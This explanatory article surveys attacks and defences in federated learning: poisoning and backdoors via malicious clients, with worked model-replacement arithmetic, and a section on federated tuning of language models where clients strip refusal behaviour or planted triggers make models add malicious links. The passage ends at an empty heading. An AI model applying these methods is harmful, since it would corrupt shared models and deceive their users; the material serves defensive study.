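# Defending federated learning against poisoned and backdoored client models: triggered detection and zero-knowledge proof of the defence

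## How federated learning works and whom it has to trust

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, without collecting the data in one place. Each party, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the trained copy to a central server. The server combines the copies into a new shared model and sends that out again. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, coined the name at Google with phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is good training material and much of it is private. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, list Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's iOS 13 among the early products to use it, and also list proposals from drug discovery, medical records and reinsurance.

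Federated learning keeps raw data with its owners, but it also lets every client directly change the shared model. A malicious client can use this access to degrade the model or plant hidden behaviour in it. Defences against such clients normally run on the server, where clients cannot observe them.

### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. The server picks some or all of the clients and broadcasts the current global model to them; the model is in effect a long list of numbers, its parameters. Each client then trains the model on its own data, adjusting the parameters step by step so that the errors on its local examples shrink. The result is that client's local model. The client submits it, and the server combines all the submissions into the next global model. The standard rule for combining them, which McMahan and colleagues introduced, is Federated Averaging, or FedAvg:

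$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the local model from client $k$, $n_k$ is the number of training examples that client holds, and $n$ is the total over all $K$ clients. Each local model is weighted in proportion to the number of examples its client holds.

Averaging the parameters of neural networks does not generally produce a useful model. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images. When the two networks started from different random parameters, their average performed badly. When both started from the same parameters, the average did better on the full training set than either network alone. This is why each round begins by broadcasting the global model to the clients. The broadcast has a drawback for security, because hostile clients also receive a fresh copy of the model each time.

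A small example, with invented numbers, shows the arithmetic. Suppose the model has only two parameters, currently (1.0, 2.0), and three clients train it.

| Client | Examples | Weight | Local model | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1 | (1.2, 1.9) | (0.2, −0.1) |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | (0.9, 2.2) | (−0.1, 0.2) |
| C | 600 | 0.6 | (1.1, 2.1) | (0.1, 0.1) |

The first parameter of the new global model is 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 1.1 = 1.05. The second is 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.3 × 2.2 + 0.6 × 2.1 = 2.11.

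The last column holds each client's update, which is the difference between its local model and the global model it started from. Under FedAvg a client can send either its local model or its update, because adding the weighted average of the updates, (0.05, 0.11), to the starting model, (1.0, 2.0), gives the same new model as averaging the local models. The choice matters a great deal, however, for a defence that compares submissions with one another. A common measure of likeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The local models of A and B have a cosine similarity of about 0.98, while their updates have one of −0.8. The local models look alike because both contain the same starting point, which outweighs each client's changes in the comparison.

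If client A is malicious and submits 11.2 instead of 1.2 as its first parameter, the new global value becomes 2.05 instead of 1.05. A client with a tenth of the data has roughly doubled a parameter of the shared model, and the averaging rule sets no limit on how much further it could go.

### Uneven data, and how many clients there are

Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every example comes from the same source independently of the others. In federated learning, this means the clients' datasets look as if the examples had been divided among them at random. Real datasets seldom look like that, because one person's phone reflects that person's habits and one hospital's records reflect the patients who live nearby. With such non-IID data, as McMahan and colleagues put it, a client's own training objective may be "an arbitrarily bad approximation" of the common one. Honest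 local models then differ, sometimes widely.

The number of clients matters nearly as much. In the cross-device setting, the clients are phones or sensors. Avent and colleagues put the population at up to ten billion, with between 50 and 5,000 devices taking part in a typical round. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are organisations such as banks or hospitals, typically 2 to 100 of them; *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) likewise gives "within a hundred" as the usual size. An organisation has a known identity and can take part in round after round, so the server can compare its updates over time. A phone will probably take part in a given training task only once, so the server has no earlier updates to compare. Avent and colleagues note that an attacker with a single client may be insignificant among millions of phones but could have "enormous impact" among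 a few organisations.

### What the server cannot see

The server receives each client's parameters but not its training data, so it cannot check that the client trained on real records with honest labels, or that it trained at all. In the plain protocol, it also cannot check the number of examples a client reports, which sets the client's weight. If client A in the table claimed 9,100 examples instead of 100, its weight would rise from 0.1 to 0.91.

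The server can judge a client only by its submitted model, which it can compare with other submissions or with earlier models. Non-IID data make that comparison ambiguous. A children's hospital in a consortium of general hospitals will send unusual models because its patients are different, and a hostile client's models may look about as unusual. *FedDLAD*, a framework for detecting backdoor attacks, names two resulting mistakes. In the "insider threat", malicious clients go undetected in the group the server trusts. In "benign exclusion", the server discards the work of legitimate clients. Excluding an honest client may well remove data that no other client has, and in a consortium of ten it also removes a tenth of the membership.

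Attackers have two broad aims. Untargeted poisoning, also called a Byzantine attack after the term in distributed computing for participants that behave arbitrarily, lowers the accuracy of the global model or keeps training from converging. A backdoor makes the model err on inputs the attacker chooses while it works normally on everything else. In an example from Avent and colleagues, an attacker adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and labels them "bird". Anyone who later adds the mark to a picture of a green car can make the model call it a bird. Some backdoors need no mark, because the attacker can train the model to call all green cars birds. Some attacks are hard to place in either class, such as one that ruins the model for all but a few clients.

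Because the aims differ, a defender needs two measures. Main-task accuracy is the share of untampered test inputs that the global model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs on which the model gives the answer the attacker wants. The experiments in *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2025) show that accuracy alone can miss an attack. They use MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a fifth of the clients malicious and plain FedAvg on the server. When the malicious clients used sign flipping, which reverses the direction of what they send, accuracy fell to 0.10, about the level of random guessing among ten digits. Under a backdoor attack, accuracy stayed at 0.99, but the attack succeeded on 98% of the inputs that carried the attacker's pattern.

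Attack success rates from different papers are not always comparable. *STAR-FL* (2026) takes inputs from one class selected by the attacker, adds the pattern, and counts how many the model assigns to the attacker's target class. The MNIST experiments do not restrict the patterned inputs to one class. Accuracy also needs careful interpretation, because a defence can itself lower it. The benchmark *BackFed* (2025) isolates this effect by training a model from scratch with the defence on and no attacker present.

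### What the clients cannot see

McMahan and colleagues conceded at the outset that "some trust of the server" is still necessary. *PRoVEFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) lists what a dishonest server can do: give some clients skewed weights, drop honest clients' updates, alter updates before combining them, or collude with hostile clients and let their submissions through. A client sees only the global model that comes back, so it would have no direct way to detect that the operator had promised to screen out poisoned models and then skipped the screening, perhaps only to save computing time.

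The server cannot publish every client's update for the others to repeat its calculation without compromising privacy, because updates carry traces of the data that produced them. Kasyap and colleagues describe attacks that reconstruct training examples from shared gradients, the directions of adjustment from which updates come. McMahan and colleagues point out that in a simple text model, the non-zero entries of the gradient may reveal exactly which words a user typed.

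A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way around this obstacle. It lets a prover, here the server, convince verifiers, here the clients, that it has carried out a stated computation correctly on inputs they never see. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos et al., 2026) sets out three properties that such a proof must have. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince an honest verifier of a true statement. Soundness means that a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false one. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. The proof covers only whether the computation was executed correctly, so a server that faithfully runs a poor detection rule can produce a valid proof even when the rule lets a poisoned model through.

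### The usual threat model

A threat model lists what a defender assumes the attackers can do. Lesaignoux and colleagues give one of the most explicit for the cross-silo setting. They assume that up to half of the clients may be malicious. These clients may know the learning task and the training procedure, share information and coordinate, and send any parameters they like. Honest clients cannot see each other's models. The server receives every model in readable form and may deviate from the agreed procedure in any way. For example, it may leave out, reweight or replace submissions, tamper with scores or thresholds along the way, or report a result that does not follow from the submissions.

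*Kick Bad Guys Out!* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2023) makes nearly the same assumptions for its defence, CustodianFL: at least half of the clients are honest, and the server is not fully trustworthy. It adds that attackers may be adaptive, meaning that they observe the defence and shape their submissions to pass it. This assumption is prudent, because an attacker who begins with little knowledge of the system can gather more from round to round, up to complete knowledge, as *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, observes.

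The limit is one half because a server without its own data can recognise a hostile model only by its distance from what most clients send, or from a global model that most clients shaped. If hostile clients outnumber honest ones and coordinate, the honest models become the outliers. At exactly half, which both papers allow, neither group is a majority, so the comparison cannot show which one is hostile. The limit is a convention, though, and nobody derived it from attacks on working systems. In 2019 Avent and colleagues still listed as open questions what fraction of compromised clients is reasonable to assume, and whether one adversary is likely to control both the server and many clients.

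### CustodianFL and its three requirements

CustodianFL is a system designed to deal with both hostile clients and an unaccountable server. Shanshan Han of the University of California, Irvine, and her co-authors first posted the paper on 6 October 2023, and it had reached a sixth version by 19 October 2025. The abstract of that version calls the method RedJasper, so either name may appear in the literature. Han and colleagues presented it as CustodianFL on 23 February 2026 in San Diego at PRISM, a workshop on attack investigation held alongside the NDSS security symposium.

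They begin from three requirements for a defence that someone could actually deploy:

1. It should act only when an attack may have happened, and leave ordinary rounds alone.
2. When it does act, it should identify the malicious local models accurately and remove or blunt their effect without harming the honest ones.
3. It should let clients check that the server ran it, without relying on the server's goodwill.

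Han and colleagues justify the first requirement by arguing that attacks on real systems are infrequent, whereas many defences reweight or discard submissions in every round and so reduce accuracy even when nobody is attacking. They cite no count of real attacks, but their general point holds as long as the great majority of rounds are attack-free. The second requirement is difficult because of the problem of the children's hospital, and with non-IID data a defence can probably meet it only partly. Zero-knowledge proofs address the third requirement and also let the server keep its detection thresholds secret from the clients it is screening.

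The design has two stages. The first is a trigger check, which Han and colleagues call cross-round detection. It compares each client's local model with the previous global model and, where there is one, the client's own earlier submission. If every model is similar enough, the server averages them all as usual. If any model falls short, the server runs the removal step, called cross-client detection, which scores all the clients by their distance from a reference model and excludes those that are too far away. Running the removal step only when triggered avoids excluding honest clients in rounds without an attack, but if every model passes the trigger check, any poisoned ones enter the average at full weight.

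## How malicious clients poison or backdoor the shared model

An attacker benefits greatly if its updates look ordinary to the server, which can measure an update's length, direction and distance from the other updates. Attacks range from those that stand out on all of these measures to those that stand out on none. To stay hidden, an attacker usually needs more knowledge or more clients, or has to accept doing less damage.

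*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who takes over a client and controls its training data, learning rate and number of passes over the data. The attacker can also edit the finished parameters before submitting them, and can change all of this from round to round, but cannot control the server's combination rule or the training of honest clients. Tampering only with the training data is data poisoning, while also interfering with training or editing the parameters is model poisoning.

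### Crude submissions

The simplest attack is to submit random numbers instead of training. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), short for "systematization of knowledge", tested 15 attacks against 17 defences. Its random attacker draws each entry of its update from a normal distribution centred on zero, and a larger variance does more harm. This noise is recognisable mainly by its length. Its direction does little to distinguish it, because in a model with millions of parameters a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given update, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that honest updates are also almost perpendicular to one another. Zhang and colleagues add that noise becomes harder to recognise late in training, when honest updates come to resemble draws from a normal distribution.

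A client can also submit a model whose parameters are all zero. If nine of ten equally weighted clients return a model close to $w$ and the tenth returns zeros, the average is about $0.9w$, so every parameter shrinks by about a tenth in one round. An all-zero update is much milder, because it leaves the client's copy of the global model unchanged and only slows learning a little. An all-zero model has no direction, so its cosine similarity to any other model is undefined, and a check that uses this measure needs a separate rule for it.

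In sign flipping, the client trains honestly to compute its update $g$, then submits $-\lambda g$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength. With $\lambda = 1$, the submitted update has the same length as the honest one but points in the opposite direction. Client A in the earlier three-client example would send (−0.2, 0.1) instead of (0.2, −0.1). The flip is glaring if the server compares updates, because the cosine similarity between these two is −1. It is nearly invisible if the server compares whole local models, because A's model would be (0.8, 2.1) instead of (1.2, 1.9), and those have a cosine similarity of 0.98, about the same as the honest models of A and B.

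None of these attacks requires any knowledge of the other clients or of the defence.

### Poisoned training data

A client can harm the shared model while following the training procedure exactly. In label flipping, it trains on real inputs with wrong labels. These labels may be random, all set to one class the attacker chooses, or assigned by a fixed rule, such as changing the digit 0 to 9, 1 to 8, and so on. The attacker needs only its own data. Because the updates come from ordinary training, their length does not reveal the attack, although they push the model towards wrong answers.

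In BadNets, an early backdoor attack, the client stamps a small patch on some of its images and relabels them, as with the marked green cars described earlier. Its other examples keep their correct labels, so the model learns to misclassify only images with the patch. To trigger the backdoor later, the attacker must also be able to get the patch onto the input image.

How well this works depends on how often the attacker takes part. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. The server drew ten of the 100 clients at random each round, and the attack success rate stayed at 10%, the level of chance. Averaging dilutes a malicious update, and later honest rounds overwrite what remains. Zhang and colleagues had every client take part in every round, so the malicious ones could keep renewing the backdoor. BadNets then succeeded on 74%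 of the CIFAR-10 inputs carrying the trigger pattern, averaged over all the defences. A consortium of hospitals, where the same few members train every time, is much closer to this second setup than to a random draw.

### Model replacement

Bagdasaryan and colleagues found a way round the dilution: the attacker can compensate for it in advance. Suppose that $n$ clients carry equal weight, that $w_g$ is the current global model, and that the attacker is client $n$ and has trained a backdoored model $x$. The server will compute

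$$w' = w_g + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w_i - w_g)$$

The attacker wants $w'$ to equal $x$. Putting $x$ in place of $w'$ and solving for the attacker's own submission gives

$$w_n = w_g + n(x - w_g) - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(w_i - w_g)$$

The attacker cannot see the last sum, which contains the honest updates. But as training converges, honest clients pull in different directions and their updates largely cancel. The sum is then close to zero, and the attacker can submit

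$$w_n \approx w_g + n(x - w_g)$$

In an invented example, ten clients train a global model with parameters (1.0, 2.0), and one of them is an attacker who wants to replace it with a backdoored model, (1.3, 1.8). The attacker multiplies the difference between the two models, (0.3, −0.2), by ten, adds the result to the global model and submits (4.0, 0.0). If the nine honest updates sum to zero, the average is ((9 × 1.0 + 4.0) / 10, (9 × 2.0 + 0.0) / 10) = (1.3, 1.8), which is the backdoored model. If they sum to (0.2, −0.1) instead, the average is (1.32, 1.79), which differs from the backdoored model by a tenth of that sum.

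Scaling makes the update ten times as long and leaves its direction unchanged. A server will detect this immediately if it measures the length of updates, but not if it compares only their directions. When clients have unequal weights, the multiplier is one divided by the attacker's weight. If an attacker overstates how much data it has to raise its weight from 0.1 to 0.91, as client A could, it needs a multiplier of only about 1.1 instead of 10, so its update keeps an almost normal length.

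An attacker who does not know the multiplier has to find it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest raising it round by round and testing each new global model for the backdoor. In their tests, a multiplier below the exact value still gave high success, and the submitted model lay closer to the global model.

"How To Backdoor Federated Learning" tests a backdoor attack on CIFAR-10 and on next-word prediction with posts by 83,293 Reddit users, of whom 100 took part per round. One backdoor made the model label cars with racing stripes as birds, and another made it complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". When a single malicious client attacked in a single round, the attack success rate immediately jumped to almost 100% without reducing main-task accuracy, then fell as honest clients went on training. Even a poorly chosen word backdoor lasted for more than 20 rounds. Backdoors planted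 very early in training disappeared quickly, while those planted after round 1,000 of 10,000 tended to stay, because by then the honest updates mostly cancelled each other out and were less likely to overwrite them.

Data poisoning needed many more clients than model replacement for a similar effect. On CIFAR-10, model replacement with 1% of the clients worked as well as data poisoning with 20%. In word prediction, model replacement reached an average success of 50% with 8 malicious clients among some 80,000. For data poisoning to match this, Bagdasaryan and colleagues give 400 clients in their introduction but 2.5% of all clients, or about 2,000, in their results. The exact ratio is therefore unclear, but it is at least 50 to 1.

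They also built versions that limit how anomalous the submission looks. In "constrain-and-scale", the attacker trains its model to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{class} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{ano}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{class}$ measures errors on both clean and backdoored examples, $\mathcal{L}_{ano}$ measures how unusual the model looks by the server's own test, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. The attacker must know that test. A simpler version, "train-and-scale", trains the backdoored model freely and then scales the update only up to the greatest length $S$ that the server tolerates. If the server keeps $S$ secret, the attacker can sacrifice one of its clients by submitting longer and longer updates until the server bans it. It can also train several models itself and see how long ordinary updates are.

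Several malicious clients can split the attack among themselves, so that each sends a shorter update. With 5 malicious clients among 100, the submissions fell within the normal range of lengths and the backdoor still worked half the time. When the server compared each submission with the previous global model by cosine similarity, as CustodianFL's trigger check does, constrain-and-scale kept the similarity high and was more successful than train-and-scale.

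### Staying inside the spread of honest updates

Honest updates differ, and the more they differ, the more room an attacker has to hide among them. "A Little Is Enough" exploits this one parameter at a time. The attackers estimate the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the honest updates for each parameter, and all of them submit $\mu - z\sigma$. They want $z$ as large as possible, on one condition: enough honest clients must lie even farther out on the same side to form a majority together with the attackers. A server that takes the median will then land on the malicious value or beyond it. With $n$ clients, $f$ of them malicious, and normally distributed updates, the largest $z$ satisfies

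$$\Phi(z) < \frac{n - \lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor}{n - f}$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$ standard deviations. For 100 clients with 20 malicious, the right-hand side is 49/80, and $z$ comes to about 0.29. On any one parameter, roughly three-quarters of the honest clients are then farther from the mean than the attackers are. With 40 malicious clients, $z$ rises to about 0.90.

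The Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks use distances between whole updates to limit how far a malicious update strays. In both, the attackers start from the average honest update and push it as far as the limit allows in a harmful direction, such as directly opposite to that average. Min-Max keeps the malicious update's distance from every honest update within the largest distance between any two honest updates. Min-Sum instead keeps the sum of its squared distances to all honest updates within the range expected of an honest update.

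Suppose the honest updates all lie at distance $r$ from their mean, in mutually perpendicular directions. By Pythagoras, any two of them are $\sqrt{2}\,r$ apart. A malicious update pushed in another perpendicular direction can then also move a distance $r$ from the mean before it breaks the Min-Max limit, so it is no more of an outlier than any honest update. When the updates are averaged, the honest deviations largely cancel, while the malicious ones add up because they all point the same way.

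In the Mimic attack, malicious clients all copy the update of one honest client, which gives that client's data too much influence on the shared model. If the malicious members of a hospital consortium all copied one general hospital, for example, the children's hospital's data would have less influence. The copied updates don't push the model in a harmful direction, and a server that checks only the content of submissions cannot tell them from the original.

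Two other attacks in the benchmark need similar information. Inner product manipulation reverses the honest clients' combined update, whereas sign flipping reverses only the malicious client's own update. The Fang attack moves each parameter against its current direction of change and looks for the largest step that the server's combination rule will still accept.

Zhang and colleagues measured the accuracy that remained under each attack, averaged over their defences, two training algorithms, and both even and uneven data.

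| Attack | What the attacker needs to know | MNIST accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 95.1 | 71.2 |
| Random noise | nothing | 66.5 | 50.3 |
| Sign flipping | nothing | 57.9 | 54.2 |
| Inner product manipulation | honest updates | 56.4 | 65.5 |
| A Little Is Enough | mean and spread of honest updates | 57.6 | 70.1 |
| Min-Max | honest updates | 60.3 | 65.7 |
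| Min-Sum | honest updates | 57.3 | 65.7 |
| Fang | other attackers' models; the server's rule or a guess at it | 60.9 | 50.5 |
| Mimic | one honest update | 93.7 | 65.5 |

The crude attacks did at least as much damage as most of the refined ones. On CIFAR-10, random noise lowered accuracy by 21 points and "A Little Is Enough" lowered it by one. Zhang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to the small $z$ that the attack's formula produces. These figures are averages over defences of very different quality, so they are a poor guide to the risk to any one system. Uneven data mattered more than the averages suggest. When clients sent a gradient after every training step, Min-Max left MNIST accuracy at 87.2% with evenly distributed data and at 27.6% with uneven data. Uneven (non-IID) data make honest gradients differ more from one another, and the attack uses that wider range to send more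 extreme gradients.

Most of these attackers need to see what honest clients submit, which is a strong assumption in a consortium where members send their models privately to the server. An attacker without that access can train models on its own data and use them to estimate what honest clients submit. This estimate becomes less accurate as the clients' data become less alike.

An attacker may also want only modest damage. *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that steers the global model to a chosen level of accuracy, for example 10% below normal. The attacker makes a reference model of that quality, which it can do by stopping training early. In each round it measures the gap between the global model and the reference, and the malicious clients submit models that close the gap at a speed the attacker sets.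 The steering rule comes from sliding mode control, an engineering method for holding a system on course despite disturbances. By default the attacker controls 10% of the clients. It does not need to know the server's rule for combining client models, because it estimates each round how the global model responds to its submissions. A company would gain a commercial advantage if a competitor's model lost a few points of accuracy this way, and the competitor might well blame difficult data.

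### Splitting the pattern, rare inputs and quiet parameters

An attacker who controls several clients can divide a backdoor among them. In a distributed backdoor attack (DBA), each malicious client trains on one piece of an input pattern, and the attacker later presents the whole pattern to trigger the backdoor. The clients only have to agree beforehand on who takes which piece. The original DBA paper reported that the attack was stronger, longer-lasting and harder to detect than one by a single attacker using the whole pattern, and many later attacks built on the idea.

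In *SoK*, a systematization from November 2026, Lian, Zeng and Wang show that the comparison was unfair because the distributed attack split the pattern and also used more attackers, who submitted more poisoned updates. None of the 19 attack studies they reviewed had compared a split pattern with a whole one delivered by the same number of attackers. They did so in 875 training runs, comparing one attacker with the whole pattern, four attackers who each had the whole pattern, and four who each had one piece. Most runs had 100 clients, of which the server drew ten at random per round.

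Going from one attacker to four, or to fourteen in some runs, strengthened the backdoor in every configuration and repetition, raising the attack success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. Splitting the pattern among the same attackers changed the rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions had the same tuning. Lian and colleagues also recreated the original setting, in which the attackers inject scaled updates one after another. After 100 honest rounds, the success rate for four attackers who each had a piece of the pattern was 8.5 points higher than for one attacker who injected once. For four attackers who each had the whole pattern, it was 22.8 points higher. A single attacker who injected four times came within 6.1 points of the four with the whole pattern.

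Splitting the pattern did help when the pieces were far apart. With the pieces close together in one corner of the image, as is usual, the split version on CIFAR-10 ended 9.6 points behind the whole pattern after 100 honest rounds. With one piece in each corner, it ended 16.6 points ahead. In models trained on the pieces, the best single piece achieved a median of 86% of the whole pattern's success, against 19% in models trained on the whole pattern. An attacker may therefore need to show only one piece, and a defender who tests only the whole pattern can miss this. Each configuration was repeated five times. The experiments covered only image patches, so the results may not hold for text.

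Edge-case backdoors use inputs that hardly any honest client has, rather than an added pattern. For MNIST, the attacker can take digits from ARDIS, a collection of historical handwriting, and give them a wrong label. Few examples from honest clients resemble these digits, so honest training does little to correct the error. The attacker needs such inputs and some idea of what the other clients' data lack. The attacker can also limit the size of its update during training so that it passes a size check.

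Neurotoxin applies the same idea to the model's parameters. The attacker puts the backdoor only in the parameters that honest training changes least, so that later honest rounds don't overwrite it. The attacker can identify these parameters from changes in the global model, without access to individual clients' updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already seen the effect by accident. In their word-prediction model, 94% of the parameters belonged to individual words, and clients changed only those for words in their own data, so backdoors built on rare sentences lasted.

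In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, none of these refinements beat the plain BadNets patch on average. BadNets succeeded on 73% of inputs on MNIST and 74% on CIFAR-10. Edge-case backdoors reached 60% and 41%, Neurotoxin 52% and 26%, and DBA 40% and 63%. Model replacement reached 58% and 57%, but it reduced MNIST accuracy to 70%. Zhang and colleagues think BadNets does well because it has few settings to tune. Their averages measure success but not persistence, which Neurotoxin is designed to improve.

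### Patterns that look natural

A coloured patch in the corner of a picture is a convenient backdoor trigger for research but would look odd in real use. Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Beyond Corner Patches*, instead used objects that a person could wear or put in place. Sunglasses made a model that recognises hair colour from photographs of faces give the attacker's chosen answer, "black hair". A small blue cap above a stop sign made a model that reads German traffic signs classify it as a priority sign. An image-editing model that follows written instructions added the sunglasses and caps to existing pictures.

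Each malicious client kept clean and edited versions of the same pictures. It trained its model to label the clean version correctly and to give the edited version the label the attacker chose. One further term in the training objective pushed the model's internal representations of the two versions apart, and another penalised distance from the global model. The attacker needed full control of its own clients' training but did not need to see anyone else's.

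Herath and colleagues used eight clients, two of them malicious, and all eight took part in every round. Each malicious client held 300 edited faces or 100 edited stop signs. Under plain averaging, the sunglasses trigger worked on 81% of test faces with one type of network and 92% with another, and the cap trigger worked on every stop sign. Accuracy on clean faces with the first network was 84.5%, against 86.0% when only the honest clients trained. A simpler attacker that trained on the edited pictures without the extra terms did nearly as well, at 77%, 92% and 97% respectively. The extra terms helped mainly when the server filtered out unusual submissions. The setup favours the attacker, who controls a quarter of all clients in every round. The test pictures were also edited, so the experiment does not show how the backdoor would respond to real sunglasses.

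### Federated tuning of language models

Organisations can also use federated learning to adapt a large language model. In federated instruction tuning, each client trains on pairs of instructions and responses. To save computing and communication, it usually leaves the model unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, which it sends to the server. A malicious client has the same freedom here as in other federated learning. According to *FedGraph* (2026), it can choose whether to use one or several patterns, what share of examples to poison, how to train and which updates to upload.

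Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, describe an attack that needs no trigger pattern. Commercial language models learn to refuse harmful requests. The malicious clients train on harmful requests paired with answers that comply, and averaging passes this behaviour to the shared model. The attacker needs only its own training data, which it can take from public safety datasets that label unsafe answers, or generate with another language model. In the experiments, the attack lowered the rate of safe responses by up to 70%. Ye and colleagues say the server has trouble detecting the attack because honest clients also teach the model to answer directly and in detail, so honest and malicious training change the parameters in similar ways.

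Backdoors can enter the shared model even when every client is honest. Companies often train on user conversations, crowdsourced answers or public datasets, and an outsider can plant poisoned examples in all of them. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) simulated this with ten clients, two question-answering datasets and two open seven-billion-parameter language models. The backdoor's trigger was either the ordinary word "Firstly" or a set of meaningless fragments such as "cf".

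With 10% of the training data poisoned and spread over all clients, the attack success rate was between 93% and nearly 100%, depending on the model, dataset and pattern. With 2% poisoned, it still exceeded 70%. The attack was much weaker when the poison was concentrated in a few clients. When 10% of clients each had 10% of their examples poisoned, the backdoor worked less than 1% of the time, rising to more than 60% when 40% of clients did. The outsider needs only a way to tamper with the data that clients collect, and does not control any client, training or submission.

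*ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping team, repeated the test with 25 clients, 10% of each client's data poisoned, and a wider range of patterns. In every case the attacker wanted the model to add a malicious link to its answer. Without a defence, the attack success rates (%) on four question-answering datasets were as follows.

| Pattern | WebQA | FreebaseQA | CoQA | NQ |
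|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless fragments | 98.1 | 78.2 | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| An inserted sentence | 95.4 | 94.3 | 99.2 | 99.6 |
| Words spread over several parts of the prompt | 21.5 | 48.0 | 96.8 | 99.2 |
| Text rewritten in biblical style | 92.3 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.3 |

The biblical style contains no fixed word that a filter could look for, and it worked about as well as the inserted sentence. The scattered words were the only trigger that often failed, and they did so only on the two datasets with short prompts.

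Comparing clients' updates works less well when every client holds poisoned data, because there is no clean majority for a poisoned update to differ from. Poisoned updates also become harder to distinguish later in training. Zhao and colleagues knew which clients held poisoned data, which a server does not, so they could estimate the direction in which the backdoor pushed the model by subtracting the average update of clean clients from that of affected ones. The share of each global update that lay in this direction rose quickly in the early rounds, peaked and then declined for the rest of training. Once the model has learned the backdoor, the poisoned examples produce almost no error and so hardly change the parameters. The affected clients' updates then come to look like everyone else's, although the backdoor remains in the model.

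## Choosing a defence: what it must know beforehand and what it costs when nobody attacks

Every defence compares a client's submission with a reference, such as other clients' submissions, the same client's earlier ones, or an update computed from trusted data. Each comparison relies on an assumption that may be false for a given group of clients. Most defences also run in every round, so they change the shared model even when every client is honest.

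### Krum and multi-Krum

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that a single hostile client can set any weighted average of the clients' updates to any value. Choosing the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others is also unsafe, because two attackers can cooperate. One submits a very distant update, which pulls the average of all updates away from the honest ones. The other submits that average, which always has the smallest total squared distance.

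Their rule, Krum, therefore ignores distant submissions. The operator tells it the number of attackers to expect, $f$. Each of the $n$ updates $g_i$ then gets the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $g_i$. Krum uses the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. Multi-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores.

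Krum's proof assumes that honest clients draw their data from the same distribution and that their gradients are accurate. The gradients' typical distance from the true gradient, multiplied by a factor $\eta(n,f)$, must be less than the true gradient's length. With ten clients, the factor is about 4.8 for one attacker and 9.1 for three. Gradients that accurate would have a cosine similarity to one another of at least about 0.96. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found honest updates almost perpendicular to one another, so the guarantee probably does not cover networks like theirs. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) reports an attack outside the guarantee in which Krum, choosing among ten clients, picked the malicious client's update in 26 of 40 rounds.

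Krum also discards honest updates when nobody attacks. Suppose that ten honest hospitals hold equal amounts of data and that, for one parameter, six send updates very close to 0 and four send updates very close to 1. The plain average is 0.4. Krum keeps one of the six and returns 0. Multi-Krum with $m=5$ keeps five of the six and also returns 0, so it discards half the submissions and the four hospitals in the minority have no influence. With $m=9$, it returns 0.33.

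If all ten hospitals had similar data, the defence would tend to select a different five each round. The main drawback would then be noise, since an average of five independent updates has twice the variance of an average of ten. With uneven data, the defence can exclude the same unusual hospitals every round.

*Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) uses this same six-to-four split to prove a lower bound on Krum's worst-case error. The error is the squared distance between a rule's output and the honest average, divided by the variance of the honest updates. With ten clients, Krum's worst-case error is at least 0.67 even when $f$ is zero. The paper's upper bound for multi-Krum is smallest when the rule keeps as many models as there are honest clients ($m = n-f$).

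They present this as the first proof that multi-Krum is robust, but *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had already given a bound for a slightly changed version. Under that bound, the distance between the rule's output and the honest average is at most a multiple of the largest distance between two honest updates. For ten clients and one attacker, the multiple is 2.06 when the rule keeps one model, 1.14 when it keeps five and 0.23 when it keeps nine. An operator who is confident that there is at most one attacker therefore has little reason to discard half the models.

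### Krum with the wrong attacker count

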